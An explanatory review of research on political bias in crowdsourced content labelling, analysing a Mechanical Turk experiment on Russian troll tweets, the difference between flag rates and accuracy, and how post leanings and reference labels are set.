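# Do crowds label liberal and conservative posts equally accurately? Measuring, explaining and reducing the difference

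## What it means for a crowd to label one side less accurately

In crowd labelling, many people, each working alone, sort large numbers of items into categories. On social media, the items are posts and the categories include "political", "toxic" and "misleading". Labellers may earn a few cents per task or volunteer.

Many platform rules depend on labelling posts or ads as political. *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) lists several. Twitter announced a ban on political advertising in 2019, Facebook required advertisers to label their political ads, Nextdoor disallowed conversations about national campaigns, and LinkedIn let its users hide political posts. Deciding which posts count as political can be hard. When the Republican candidate Mitt Romney said "binders full of women" in a 2012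 presidential debate, the phrase became a popular hashtag, and Twitter had to work out in real time why it was popular and whether it belonged among the trending topics. *PairWise*, also by Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, uses this episode to explain why companies still turn to people for difficult cases, and warns that people's mistakes may favour one political group over another. If labellers get liberal posts wrong more often than conservative ones, or the reverse, a rule that mentions neither side will still affect them unequally.

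### How several answers become one label

A platform or research team writes a question and sends each post to several labellers, who normally answer without seeing one another's work. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues asked some of their labellers only "Is this political?" and had three people judge each post. Other projects use more labellers per post. In *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (2023), ten workers judged the party of the politician who posted each of 500 tweets. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used about 102,000 comments with roughly five ratings each.

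An aggregation rule then turns the answers into a single label. Majority vote is the most common rule. The one-yes rule labels a post political if at least one labeller answers yes. If three labellers answer yes, no and no, majority vote leaves the post unlabelled while the one-yes rule labels it political, so the label can depend on the choice of rule as well as on the labellers' accuracy.

Much of the research on this subject recruited its labellers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks that opened in 2005. Amazon set its closure for 30 September 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), which lists Prolific, Scale AI and Mercor among the newer competitors. Volunteers also do some of the work. On X, Meta and TikTok, ordinary users write and rate notes on other people's posts, according to *The Benefit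 of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 US midterms were the first nationwide vote since Meta replaced its American fact-checking partners with such a system, as Mantzarlis (2026) notes in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*. Meta also plans to rely less on outside contractors for content review and more on AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

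The platform's rules determine what happens to a post after it is labelled. Meta describes its measures as "remove, reduce and inform", meaning that it takes a post down, shows it to fewer people, or adds context for the reader. Labels are also used to train classifiers, the programs that sort posts automatically. Meta says it uses every decision by its human reviewers to train its technology. A mistaken label can therefore affect posts that no labeller saw.

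A crowd's label counts as mistaken if it differs from the reference label, which researchers treat as correct. The reference label usually comes from experts or fact-checkers. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues had two members of their team code the posts, using a definition of "political" from communication research. The study of politicians' tweets needed no expert because each politician's party was on record. From here on, a post "deserves" a label if its reference label is yes.

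The comparison also requires knowing each post's leaning, meaning the political side that the post favours or whose supporters its author is trying to reach. A post's leaning is different from the labeller's politics, but much of the argument about bias confuses the two.

### Three complaints under one name

People who say labelling is politically biased may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

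People who say a crowd labels one side less accurately may mean that labellers of different politics disagree, as they often do. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), crowd workers who were Republican or very conservative overrated the truthfulness of statements more than other workers did. Some researchers balance their crowds for this reason. Mechanical Turk had a documented liberal tilt, so *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), which asked twenty people about each item, reserved at least six places each for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

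Disagreement between Democratic and Republican labellers need not make labels less accurate for one side's posts than for the other's. If the two groups err in opposite directions, but equally often on liberal and conservative posts, both sides' posts can still be labelled equally accurately. Accuracy can also differ without this disagreement, if labellers of every party find one side's posts harder to recognise. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues report something close to this, with liberal-targeting posts getting the correct label less often while the labeller's party made no statistically significant difference.

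When groups disagree and there is no reference label, we can't say that one group is less accurate. Chen and Lee showed respondents the same comments and found that women asked for removal slightly more often than men (33% against 30%), and Asian respondents more often than any other racial group (39%). They treat these answers as differing standards of acceptable speech.

The dominant complaint in American politics is about each side's flag rate, the share of its posts that receive the label, rightly or wrongly. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, invited the public to comment on "technology platform censorship". *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?* (Macpherson, 2025) reviewed eight years of studies in response. Macpherson is policy director at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, so she had a stake in the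 dispute. She argues that where platforms do moderate conservative content more, they do so because it breaks their rules more often.

On X's Community Notes, where users rather than fact-checkers assess posts, 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats were flagged as misleading (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*). Account suspensions show a similar imbalance. In a sample of 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of those who shared a Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who shared a Biden hashtag by July 2021 (Mosleh, 2024, *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*).

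The same Trump-hashtag users had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites, whether professional fact-checkers or politically balanced groups of laypeople rated the sites. The agreement between the two groups makes it hard to blame the finding on liberal fact-checkers. An even-handed rule against misinformation would lead to more suspensions on the side that shared more of it, but a biased rule might too. Mosleh claims only that unequal sanctions cannot establish bias in either direction, not that bias has been ruled out.

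Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, state the distinction formally. One standard, which they call independence and others call demographic parity, requires equal flag rates:

Pr(removed | left) = Pr(removed | right)

The other, separation, allows the rates to differ as far as legitimate reasons for removal explain the difference. With J standing for those reasons, such as hate speech, it requires for every value of J:

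Pr(removed | left, J) = Pr(removed | right, J)

They tested both on 84,068 comments under 258 political YouTube videos, counting a comment as removed if it disappeared between January and June 2018. Comments under right-leaning videos disappeared more often, so removal was not independent of a video's political leaning. But those comments also contained more swearing, and the videos had drawn more dislikes. When they compared comments that were similar on these and other features, including how extreme the video was and whether it contained misinformation, they found no significant difference in removal.

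This comes much closer to measuring accuracy, but it still has problems. Political leaning is assigned to the video rather than the comment, and a comment under a right-leaning video may come from the left. J is also a proxy, because nobody checked each vanished comment against a reference label. Finally, matching on dislikes may hide some of the bias it was meant to isolate, because users can dislike a video for its politics.

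The remaining complaint is that labellers mislabel one side's posts more often. The accuracy gap measures this as the share of correct labels on one side's posts minus the share on the other side's. Whether crowds label liberal and conservative posts equally accurately depends only on this gap, not on whether the crowd is divided or flags one side's posts more often.

### The four outcomes of a yes/no label

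A post that deserves a label may get it (a true positive) or not (a false negative, or miss). A post that does not deserve the label may get it (a false positive, or wrong flag) or not (a true negative). Accuracy is the share of posts that are true positives or true negatives. The invented numbers below show how two crowds might label 100 liberal and 100 conservative posts.

| | Crowd A, liberal posts | Crowd A, conservative posts | Crowd B, liberal posts | Crowd B, conservative posts |
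|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 25 | 35 | 18 | 54 |
| False negatives (misses) | 15 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| False positives (wrong flags) | 15 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| True negatives | 45 | 55 | 72 | 36 |
| Flag rate | 40% | 40% | 26% | 58% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Crowd A flags 40 posts on each side, but it labels 30 liberal posts and only 10 conservative posts incorrectly, an accuracy gap of 20 percentage points. An audit that only counts flags would miss this gap because missed posts and wrong flags can offset each other in the count, even though both reduce accuracy.

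Crowd B flags conservative posts more than twice as often as liberal ones, but it labels both sides equally accurately. On each side, it misses 10% of the posts that deserve the label and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. The flag rates differ only because the base rate, the share of posts that truly deserve the label, is 20% for the liberal posts and 60% for the conservative ones. Someone who saw only the flag rates could not tell crowd B from a crowd that was simply harsher on conservatives.

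### Who gains from a wrong label

Whether less accurate labels hurt the side that receives them depends on which errors the crowd makes and how the platform uses the labels.

Thebault-Spieker and colleagues told their labellers they were working for a website that bans all political posts. On such a site, a miss benefits the author, whose political post stays up against the rules, while a wrong flag harms the author by removing a post that broke no rule. For a side as a whole, the number of posts left up equals the number the rule permits, plus the misses, minus the wrong flags.

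For crowd A's liberal posts, that difference is zero. Sixty should survive the ban and 60 do, although 15 authors unfairly lost a post and 15 others kept one they should have lost. At the same 70% accuracy, 90 liberal posts would stay up if all 30 errors were misses, and only 30 would if all were wrong flags. The accuracy gap is 20 points in all three cases, but the liberal side as a whole is unaffected in the first, gains 30 posts in the second and loses 30 in the third.

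Thebault-Spieker and colleagues conclude that the errors they found may advantage left-leaning content, even though liberal-targeting posts had the less accurate labels. Under a ban, this conclusion makes sense if the crowd missed more of those posts than it wrongly flagged, but an accuracy figure cannot show whether it did.

How labeling errors affect authors depends on the label and how the platform uses it. If the platform shows flagged posts to fewer people instead of removing them, a wrong flag still hurts the author and a missed one still helps, but the stakes are lower. If the label is one that authors want, such as "accurate", they benefit when the crowd applies it wrongly and are harmed when it fails to label a post that deserves it.

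With warnings on false posts, it is harder to say which side an error hurts. If labellers miss a false post aimed at liberals, its author reaches more people, but many of those people are presumably liberals, who now see a falsehood with no warning. Whether the liberal side gains depends on whether one considers its authors or its readers. Most of the political dispute is about authors. Chen and Lee focus on readers, so they count a toxic comment left up as a loss to the people it offends, regardless of how it affects its author. They simulated teams of moderators and measured how much of the toxicity that each group perceives would be removed. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

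## An experiment that found liberal-targeting posts labelled less accurately

Thebault-Spieker and colleagues found that workers given only the question "Is this political?" correctly labelled 83% of conservative-targeting tweets and 69% of liberal-targeting ones, a gap of 14 percentage points. The team had a reference label and a leaning for every tweet, so they could directly compare accuracy on the two sides. But very few of the liberal-targeting tweets were political according to the reference labels, which limits the kinds of error the workers could have made and changes which side those errors would hurt.

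### Where the tweets and their labels came from

The team found no dataset of real political posts with reliable labels, so they built one from tweets by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online. Linvill and Warren (2018), in *Troll Factories*, had collected the agency's tweets from June 2015 to December 2017 and sorted its English-language accounts by what they posted. "Left Troll" accounts sent socially liberal messages, mostly about race, and many imitated the Black Lives Matter movement. "Right Troll" accounts sent nativist and populist messages and supported Donald Trump once he was the nominee. "News Feed" accounts posed as local news services, with names such as OnlineMemphis, and linked to genuine regional news.

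Thebault-Spieker and colleagues drew 1,500 tweets at random from each of these three categories, 4,500 in all, and renamed the categories liberal-targeting, conservative-targeting and news-sharing. Each tweet has the category of its account, because Linvill and Warren had coded whole accounts rather than single tweets, using the accounts' hashtags, causes and names. A Left Troll tweet about a new rap song therefore counts as liberal-targeting. Linvill and Warren agreed closely when both coded the same 50 accounts (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

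The team therefore needed separate reference labels for "political". Two members, both with industry experience of moderating political content, coded a tenth of the tweets and agreed on about 76% of them. After discussing their disagreements, they coded another tenth and agreed on about 91%. They then split the remaining 80% between them, so only one person labelled each of those tweets. Overall, they labelled 38% of the tweets political.

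### What the workers saw

The team hired 627 US residents on Mechanical Turk, who believed they were moderating a real website. The team had invented the site, hoping the workers would behave as real moderators do, biases included. The workers learned of the deception only afterwards, and then chose whether to let the team use their answers.

Each worker judged ten tweets: two liberal-targeting, two conservative-targeting, four news-sharing, and two repeats to check the worker's consistency. The screen showed the tweet, its links, the sender's username, and the worker's stated political orientation.

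Some workers answered the bare question, while others had to apply Twitter's official policy on political content. Twitter's definition, published in November 2019, covered any reference to a candidate, party, government official, election, ballot measure, law, regulation or court outcome, according to The Japan Times (2019). Twitter treated ads about social causes such as gun control and abortion separately and allowed them with limits on targeting, as MPR News' *Twitter details political ads ban, issue ads allowed* (2019) reported. The reference labels used a different definition, from a textbook on political communication. A worker who applied Twitter's policy correctly could therefore still have a label counted as wrong, particularly for a tweet about a social cause that named no politician or law.

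### Accuracy by group, and what the regression adds

The policy raised accuracy on liberal-targeting tweets from 69% to 73% and on conservative-targeting tweets from 83% to 84%, which narrowed the gap between them from 14 points to 11. Accuracy on news-sharing tweets fell from 78% to 76%.

The team also reported precision, the share of flagged tweets that deserved the flag, and recall, the share of tweets deserving a flag that workers flagged. With the bare question, precision averaged 0.73 and recall 0.69. With the policy, they averaged 0.79 and 0.67, which suggests that workers given the policy flagged somewhat more cautiously.

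To test the differences between groups, the team fitted a logistic regression. It models the log-odds that a label is correct, where p is the probability of a correct label:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.467 − 0.555 (liberal-targeting) + 0.333 (conservative-targeting) − 0.120 (policy) + 0.394 (policy and liberal-targeting) + 0.250 (policy and conservative-targeting) − 0.193 (Democrat) − 0.151 (Republican)

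The first number, 1.467, is the starting point for a worker of neither party who labels a news-sharing tweet with the bare question. Each later number applies only when the description beside it fits. The model also has a random effect for each worker, a term that allows some people to be generally more accurate than others. It is zero for a typical worker.

The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^−x) converts the summed log-odds, x, into a probability. For a worker of neither party who is asked the bare question about a liberal-targeting tweet, x = 1.467 − 0.555 = 0.912, which gives a 71% chance of labelling the tweet correctly. The table shows the calculated probability for every combination next to the observed accuracy.

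| Tweets and question | Observed accuracy | Model: neither party | Model: Democrat | Model: Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-targeting, bare question | 69% | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| News-sharing, bare question | 78% | 81% | 78% | 79% |
| Conservative-targeting, bare question | 83% | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| Liberal-targeting, policy | 73% | 77% | 73% | 74% |
| News-sharing, policy | 76% | 79% | 76% | 77% |
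| Conservative-targeting, policy | 84% | 87% | 85% | 86% |

The crowd labelled liberal-targeting tweets significantly less accurately than news-sharing tweets (p < 0.01), and conservative-targeting tweets significantly more accurately (p < 0.05). The team did not test the two partisan groups against each other, but their coefficients differ by 0.888, or about four standard errors if we treat the two estimates as independent. That assumption is cautious because the estimates share a comparison group.

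There is much less evidence that the policy narrowed the gap. It helped liberal-targeting tweets more than news-sharing tweets, by 0.394, but that estimate is significant only at p < 0.1, not the usual 0.05. It also helped conservative-targeting tweets more than news-sharing tweets, by 0.250. The two estimates differ by only 0.144, so the gap's fall from 14 points to 11 could easily be chance.

The worker's party had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. Democrats and Republicans are within about one percentage point of each other in every row of the table. The estimates are imprecise, though. Where a worker of neither party would be right 80% of the time, the 95% interval for a Democrat runs from about 69% to 83%. The model also gives each party a single coefficient for all tweets, so it cannot show whether Democrats or Republicans were more accurate on their own side's posts.

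### Most errors on liberal-targeting tweets were probably wrong flags

According to the team, political tweets from liberal-targeting accounts made up about 4% of the whole set, those from conservative-targeting accounts about 17%, and those from news-sharing accounts about 16%. Each group is a third of the set, so the base rates within the groups are three times as high, or roughly 12%, 51% and 48%.

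| | Liberal-targeting | News-sharing | Conservative-targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of political tweets | 12% | 48% | 51% |
| Workers' accuracy, bare question | 69% | 78% | 83% |
| Workers' accuracy, policy | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| Accuracy of always answering "not political" | 88% | 52% | 49% |

Suppose that the tweets the workers saw had these base rates. Only 12 out of 100 liberal-targeting tweets should have been labelled political, so workers could have missed at most 12. They made 31 errors with the bare question, so at least 19 were false positives. With the policy they made 27 errors, of which at least 15 were false positives. Someone who always answered "not political" would have scored 88%, well above the workers in either condition.

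Nineteen is the minimum number of wrong flags, and it would require workers to have missed every political tweet in the group. Recall across all the tweets was 0.69, which suggests that workers missed about 31% of the political ones. At that rate, this group would have about 4 misses and 27 wrong flags.

Differences in how many of each group's tweets were political do not explain the accuracy gap, because on their own they would have produced a gap in the opposite direction. The workers' average precision and recall imply that, over all the tweets, they missed about 31% of political ones and wrongly flagged about 17% of the rest. If they had made errors at those rates in every group, they would have scored about 81% on liberal-targeting tweets and 76% on conservative-targeting ones, but they actually scored 69% and 83%. This suggests that the workers were unusually ready to label non-political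 tweets from liberal-targeting accounts as political.

All this assumes that the workers saw tweets like those in the full set, but one of the team's figures suggests otherwise. They write that someone who labelled ten posts by tossing a coin would achieve a precision of 0.6. Coin tosses would flag political and non-political tweets equally often, so the expected precision is the share of tweets that are political. That is about 0.38 for a set that is 38% political, and a precision of 0.6 would require 60% of the tweets to be political. Counting all partisan accounts as political and all news accounts as non-political doesn't explain the figure either, because that would make five tweets in ten political.

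The other results allow a check. Write b for the base rate among the tweets shown, P for precision and R for recall. Workers miss b(1 − R) of all tweets. They correctly flag bR, and for every correct flag they make (1 − P)/P wrong ones. The share of tweets they get wrong is therefore:

error = b × [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

With the bare question, the bracket is 0.565. Each worker saw twice as many news-sharing tweets as either partisan kind. With the groups weighted in that proportion, workers given the bare question got 23% of tweets wrong, which implies a base rate of about 41%. The same calculation for the policy gives 45%. From the base rates in the table, we would expect 40% for this mixture. If 60% of the tweets had been political, workers would have got about 34% wrong with the bare question, far more than 23%.

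The check is approximate, because the team averaged precision and recall over workers rather than pooling all the answers. It also covers the whole mixture of tweets, not just the liberal-targeting ones. But the team says it randomly sampled the 1,149 tweets that workers labelled. Even a random sample of 250 liberal-targeting tweets would seldom land more than about four points from 12%, so the figure of 0.6 is probably a mistake.

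### Why non-political tweets might have looked political

Usernames are one possible cause of the lower accuracy. The team printed a typical tweet of each kind, chosen because a median number of workers had labelled it correctly. The typical non-political tweet from a liberal-targeting account contains only a link, under the username policestateme. A worker judging it could hardly avoid using the name.

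Left Troll usernames may also have revealed more than Right Troll ones. Linvill and Warren describe Left Troll accounts called Blacktivists and BlackToLive, whereas most Right Troll accounts had little identifying information and a picture of an attractive young woman. A name like AmelieBaldwin doesn't make a tweet about sport or celebrities look political. If so, part of the gap comes from the usernames and has little to do with how workers read liberal posts. The team could have tested this by hiding the usernames from some workers, but every worker saw them.

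The other possible explanation is the reference labels. A false positive may be a careless answer, or the worker may have used a broader idea of politics than the coders did. Many people would see politics in the team's typical non-political tweet from a conservative-targeting account. It is a headline about the comedian Kathy Griffin praising the "activism" of Colin Kaepernick, the American football player who knelt during the national anthem to protest racism and police violence.

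An independent study gives some idea of how much the definition matters. In *Asymmetric Flooding as a Tool for Foreign Influence on Social Media*, Cirone and Hobbs (2022) had Mechanical Turk workers sort 450 Left Troll and 450 Right Troll tweets from the months before the 2016 election, with three workers sorting each tweet. Majorities placed about 54% of the Left Troll tweets from June to September under either politics or social justice. The share fell to about 35% for October and November, as the accounts turned to music and other entertainment. For Right Troll tweets, the shares in the two periods were 75% and 77%.

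These results support the direction of the difference in base rates, since the liberal-targeting accounts posted less about politics. But even 35% is nearly three times the 12% that the reference labels imply. Part of the gap may come from timing, because Thebault-Spieker and colleagues drew on two and a half years of tweets, and part may come from the categories. Cirone and Hobbs write in the *Supplemental Information* to their paper that they offered social justice as a separate option because coders would not necessarily count such tweets as partisan politics. If the two coders left out many tweets about race and policing that workers considered political, the workers were marked as inaccurate for using a different definition.

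The coders can't have excluded race altogether, because their typical political tweet from a liberal-targeting account is about Chicago police and protesters and carries the Black Lives Matter hashtag. Cirone and Hobbs's workers agreed with one another only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so their shares aren't a reliable standard either. To separate the explanations, someone would have to count how many of the wrongly flagged tweets were about race and how many were songs.

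### Which side the errors would help

For liberal-targeting posts as a whole, the base rates imply the opposite of the team's warning about "labeling biases that advantage left-leaning political content". Under a ban, each miss leaves up a post that should be removed, and each wrong flag removes one that should stay. With at most 12 misses and at least 19 wrong flags per 100 tweets, the liberal-targeting side ends up with at least 7 fewer tweets than the rule allows, and 31 fewer if all 31 errors were wrong flags. With Twitter's policy, the loss is between 3 and 27.

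The conservative-targeting side has no such limit. About half of its tweets were political, so its 17 errors per 100 could all have been political tweets that were missed, or all non-political tweets that were wrongly flagged. The number of flagged tweets could therefore be anywhere from 17 per 100 too low to 17 per 100 too high.

The team could be right if "left-leaning political content" is read more narrowly, as only the tweets that truly were political. Workers may have missed a larger share of those from liberal-targeting accounts than from conservative-targeting ones, which would help liberal authors who broke the rule. The team did not report recall for each group, so we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether this happened. Even if it did, workers would have wrongly flagged more tweets from liberal-targeting accounts than they missed.

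### Participant numbers that do not add up

The published paper and its preprint contain the same arithmetic errors. Of the 627 people hired, 190 did not consent after the debriefing, "another" 43 answered the repeated tweets inconsistently, and "another" 113 gave a party that clashed with their ideology, such as a conservative Democrat. Subtracting all of them leaves 281 people, but the team reports 468. Overlap between the exclusions cannot explain the difference, because removing just the 190 who did not consent leaves 437.

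Either number of participants would give a usable experiment, but the standard errors in the regression depend on which is correct. At eight different tweets each, 468 people would produce about 3,700 judgements and 281 would produce about 2,200. If the true number is 468, the data must still include some of the people the team says it excluded.

The exclusions may have affected the results. Nearly a third of those hired withheld consent once they learned of the deception, and they may have differed from the rest in their politics or in how carefully they worked. The team also dropped 113 workers whose party and ideology did not match, because it considered the group too small to analyse. If the exclusions ran in the order given, that group was more than a quarter of the 394 workers who remained at that point.

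The recall figures contain a smaller inconsistency. The team reports an average of 0.72 over all workers, but 0.69 for those given only the question and 0.67 for those given the policy. An overall average has to lie between the averages of the two groups. None of these inconsistencies directly affects the accuracy figures, but they are a reason to check the raw data before relying on a difference of a few points.

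### From troll tweets to ordinary posts

The regression has a random effect for workers but none for posts, although several workers judged each tweet, so its standard errors are probably too small. The deficit for liberal-targeting tweets is 3.8 standard errors from zero and could remain significant after a fair amount of correction, but the advantage of conservative-targeting over news-sharing tweets is only 2.0 standard errors from zero and might not. Tweets from the same account also resemble one another, and the sample came from at most 230 Left Troll accounts, with the busier ones contributing more tweets.

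Thebault-Spieker and colleagues argue that the tweets probably look like ordinary political posts, because the agency meant them to deceive, but acknowledge not knowing how far the results generalise. The agency's accounts do show detectable patterns. In *Still Out There*, Im, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2019) trained models to distinguish Russian trolls from 170,000 control accounts, and used them to look for trolls that were still active. However, a pattern that identifies an account over hundreds of tweets may not be visible in a single one, and a worker in this experiment saw at most a few tweets from any account.

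The subject matter is a bigger obstacle, because neither the Right Troll nor the Left Troll accounts are a fair sample of what American conservatives or liberals post. Linvill and Warren found that Right Troll accounts rarely mentioned taxes, abortion or regulation and often attacked mainstream Republicans, while Left Troll accounts attacked Hillary Clinton and wrote mainly about race. The base rates also reflect the agency's tactics, since it filled its liberal accounts with entertainment and kept its conservative ones focused on politics.

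Juncosa and colleagues also found a difference between the two sides' posts, in a study that did not use troll accounts. Politically mixed teams wrote better notes on Republican posts but not on Democratic ones, though note quality is not the same as label accuracy. In the troll experiment, the one-yes rule narrowed the gap in accuracy between the groups. The same workers might show a smaller gap, or one that favours the other side, if the usernames were hidden or if the liberal posts were about taxes and elections instead of being bare links and songs.

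## Deciding which side a post belongs to and what its correct label is

The 14-point gap in the troll-tweet experiment depends on two decisions the researchers made before any worker saw a tweet. They took each tweet's leaning from the account that sent it, and its correct label from two coders on their own team. Changing either decision could enlarge, shrink or reverse the gap, even if the workers' answers stayed the same.

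### Leaning by account or by outlet

Sorting by account takes little work because one judgement covers everything the account has posted. But it also assigns the account's side to posts with no politics in them, like the Left Troll tweet about a rap song.

Suppose a crowd labels partisan posts from either side with 80% accuracy and posts about music with 95% accuracy. If music makes up 60% of the posts from liberal accounts and 20% of the posts from conservative accounts, the crowd scores 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 95 = 89% on the liberal group and 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 95 = 83% on the conservative group. The six-point gap comes entirely from counting music posts as liberal or conservative based on the account that posted them. If the crowd found music posts harder to label than partisan ones, as the workers in the troll experiment may have, it would score higher on the conservative group.

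For labels such as "false" or "toxic", a researcher can fix this by putting apolitical posts in a separate group. That doesn't work when the label is "political". A post with no political content has no leaning, so separating such posts would also separate every post that the crowd could wrongly flag. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues had to get the leaning from somewhere other than the text to find out whose apolitical posts the crowd mistakes for political ones.

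For news links, researchers often judge a post's side by its outlet instead. *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (2020) describes how Bakshy, Messing and Adamic scored 500 news domains by who shared their stories on Facebook, from −1 (almost only liberals) to +1 (almost only conservatives). These scores describe an outlet's whole audience, but a single story can attract a different one. Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025) warn in *Curation Bubbles* that outlet scores can misdescribe the partisan appeal of individual stories, especially for outlets that look moderate.

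A single outlet can publish a considerable mix of left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral articles. Budak, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Fair and Balanced?*, had Mechanical Turk workers rate 10,502 political articles that fifteen US outlets published in 2013. About 20% of the New York Times's news reports were rated left-leaning, 10% right-leaning and 70% neutral. Classifying the newspaper as liberal would put all of these reports in the liberal group, though only about a fifth lean left.

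### Leaning by the text itself

Budak and colleagues asked workers how positive or negative an article was towards Democrats and, separately, towards Republicans, rather than whether it was liberal or conservative. They averaged the two answers into a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right). An article that is somewhat negative about Democrats (0.5) and neutral about Republicans (0) scores 0.25. When one worker saw the outlet's name and another did not, the two agreed 81% of the time. The ratings did not correlate with the workers' own party.

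The score measures which party looks worse in an article, and that can depend more on the events than on the writer. Stories about Republican scandals scored as left-leaning even when Fox News published them.

The politicians a post names are a poor guide to its political side, because a post may name a politician in order to attack them. Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, searched 35,014 statements checked by the fact-checking organisations PolitiFact and Snopes for the names of 3,703 politicians. The odds of naming mainly Democrats were 88% higher for false statements than for true ones, and the odds of naming mainly Republicans were about 27% lower. Judged by names alone, the false statements would seem to come disproportionately from the Democratic side. But when the researchers took hostile language into account, the false statements leaned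 slightly Republican on average.

Social media posts give readers less information than news articles do, so Shen and Rosé (2021), in *What Sounds “Right” to Me?*, used pairwise comparison. They showed workers two Reddit posts about the same person, place, organisation or ideology, one by an author active in left-leaning communities and the other by an author active in right-leaning ones. Workers chose which post was more likely to come from someone with a given leaning. Comparing two posts takes less political expertise than judging one alone, but workers always had to choose one, so the method can't identify posts that lean neither way.

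The 158 workers still agreed only weakly on the 630 pairs (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39, compared with 0.73 on the easier pairs used to screen them). Left-leaning and right-leaning workers disagreed more often than any other two groups, partly because workers were reluctant to attribute abuse of the other side to someone who shared their own politics. For example, right-leaning workers were less likely than left-leaning ones to think that a post calling Joe Biden a "pedophile" came from the right.

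This could badly distort a study of how well crowds label abuse. If right-leaning workers sorted the posts by side, they would put some of the right's most abusive posts in the left's group, and those posts are probably among the easiest to label correctly.

The workers' politics may have affected the labels in the Reddit study but not in the news study because the two studies asked different questions. Shen and Rosé asked who was likely to have written a post, which people may answer by thinking about what their own side would say. Budak and colleagues asked how a text treated each party, and most of their texts were neutral. The second question seems safer for sorting posts, ideally with raters from both parties, though nobody in these studies tried both questions on the same posts.

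### Where the correct labels come from

Whether a post is political depends on the definition used, and experts can learn to apply a definition consistently. The two coders in the troll experiment reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 in their second round, so they evidently read the definition the same way, but the workers or the platform might have preferred a different definition.

Experts agree less about whether a claim is true. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts who checked claims reached an alpha of only 0.39, so senior fact-checkers settled the final labels. They also reviewed over 200 claims that the experts had accepted and an AI judge had rejected. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or had found a real ambiguity.

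Most studies of misinformation take their labels from professional fact-checkers, using published verdicts or hiring people to produce new ones. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) reports two counts of how often fact-checking organisations agreed on the same claim, by Lim for the United States and Lelo for Brazil, and *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger one. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) hired three freelancers to research the same news articles independently. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a similar exercise with posts on X.

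| Fact-checkers | Items compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker (Lim) | 77 | 64% same verdict |
| Snopes and PolitiFact (Lee and colleagues) | 749 | 70% same rating |
| Five Brazilian organisations (Lelo) | 142 | 68% same verdict |
| Three hired fact-checkers, news articles (Allen and colleagues) | 207 | 49% unanimous, a further 42% two against one |
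| Three hired fact-checkers, posts on X (cited by Wack and Warren) | 188 | 59% agreement |

Lim considered this level of agreement (a kappa of 0.52) much too low for social science, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017). Lee and colleagues are far more positive. They read the 228 cases in which Snopes and PolitiFact gave different ratings and found only one real contradiction. One of the 228 was a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise, which Snopes rated "false" and PolitiFact rated "mostly false" because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up. Most of the other differences came from the rating scales, or from claims that were similar but not identical.

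Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) similarly found no disagreement between the Washington Post and PolitiFact about the basic truth of Donald Trump's statements. But they looked at statements that fact-checkers had called false or misleading, which leaves out many of the cases where disagreement is likely.

These results are more reassuring about fact-checkers than about reference labels. Researchers who score a crowd normally use the published ratings as they stand. Even after Lee and colleagues merged "false" with "mostly false" and "true" with "mostly true", the two organisations' labels differed for about a quarter of the claims. Researchers must also decide how to treat the middle of the scale. Chuai and colleagues counted "half true" as false, which changes more labels for one party if its politicians receive more "half true" ratings.

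Allen and colleagues' three fact-checkers also disagreed more about political articles, where agreement matters most for this subject. Their ratings correlated at 0.69 for non-political articles but only 0.56 for political ones. The team discussed the early disagreements with the fact-checkers and concluded that these reflected reasoned judgments rather than carelessness.

One remedy is to ask several fact-checkers and use their most common answer. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) used this kind of label for 135 news articles. A single fact-checker matched the most common answer of the others 72.8% of the time, and the paper used that rate as the standard for a crowd to meet.

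A majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that the fact-checkers share. A Polish fact-checker interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) described agreement among colleagues as a protection, since "there's always risk of bias". Agreement protects against one person's bias, but if most of the fact-checkers lean the same way, they may agree on a wrong answer.

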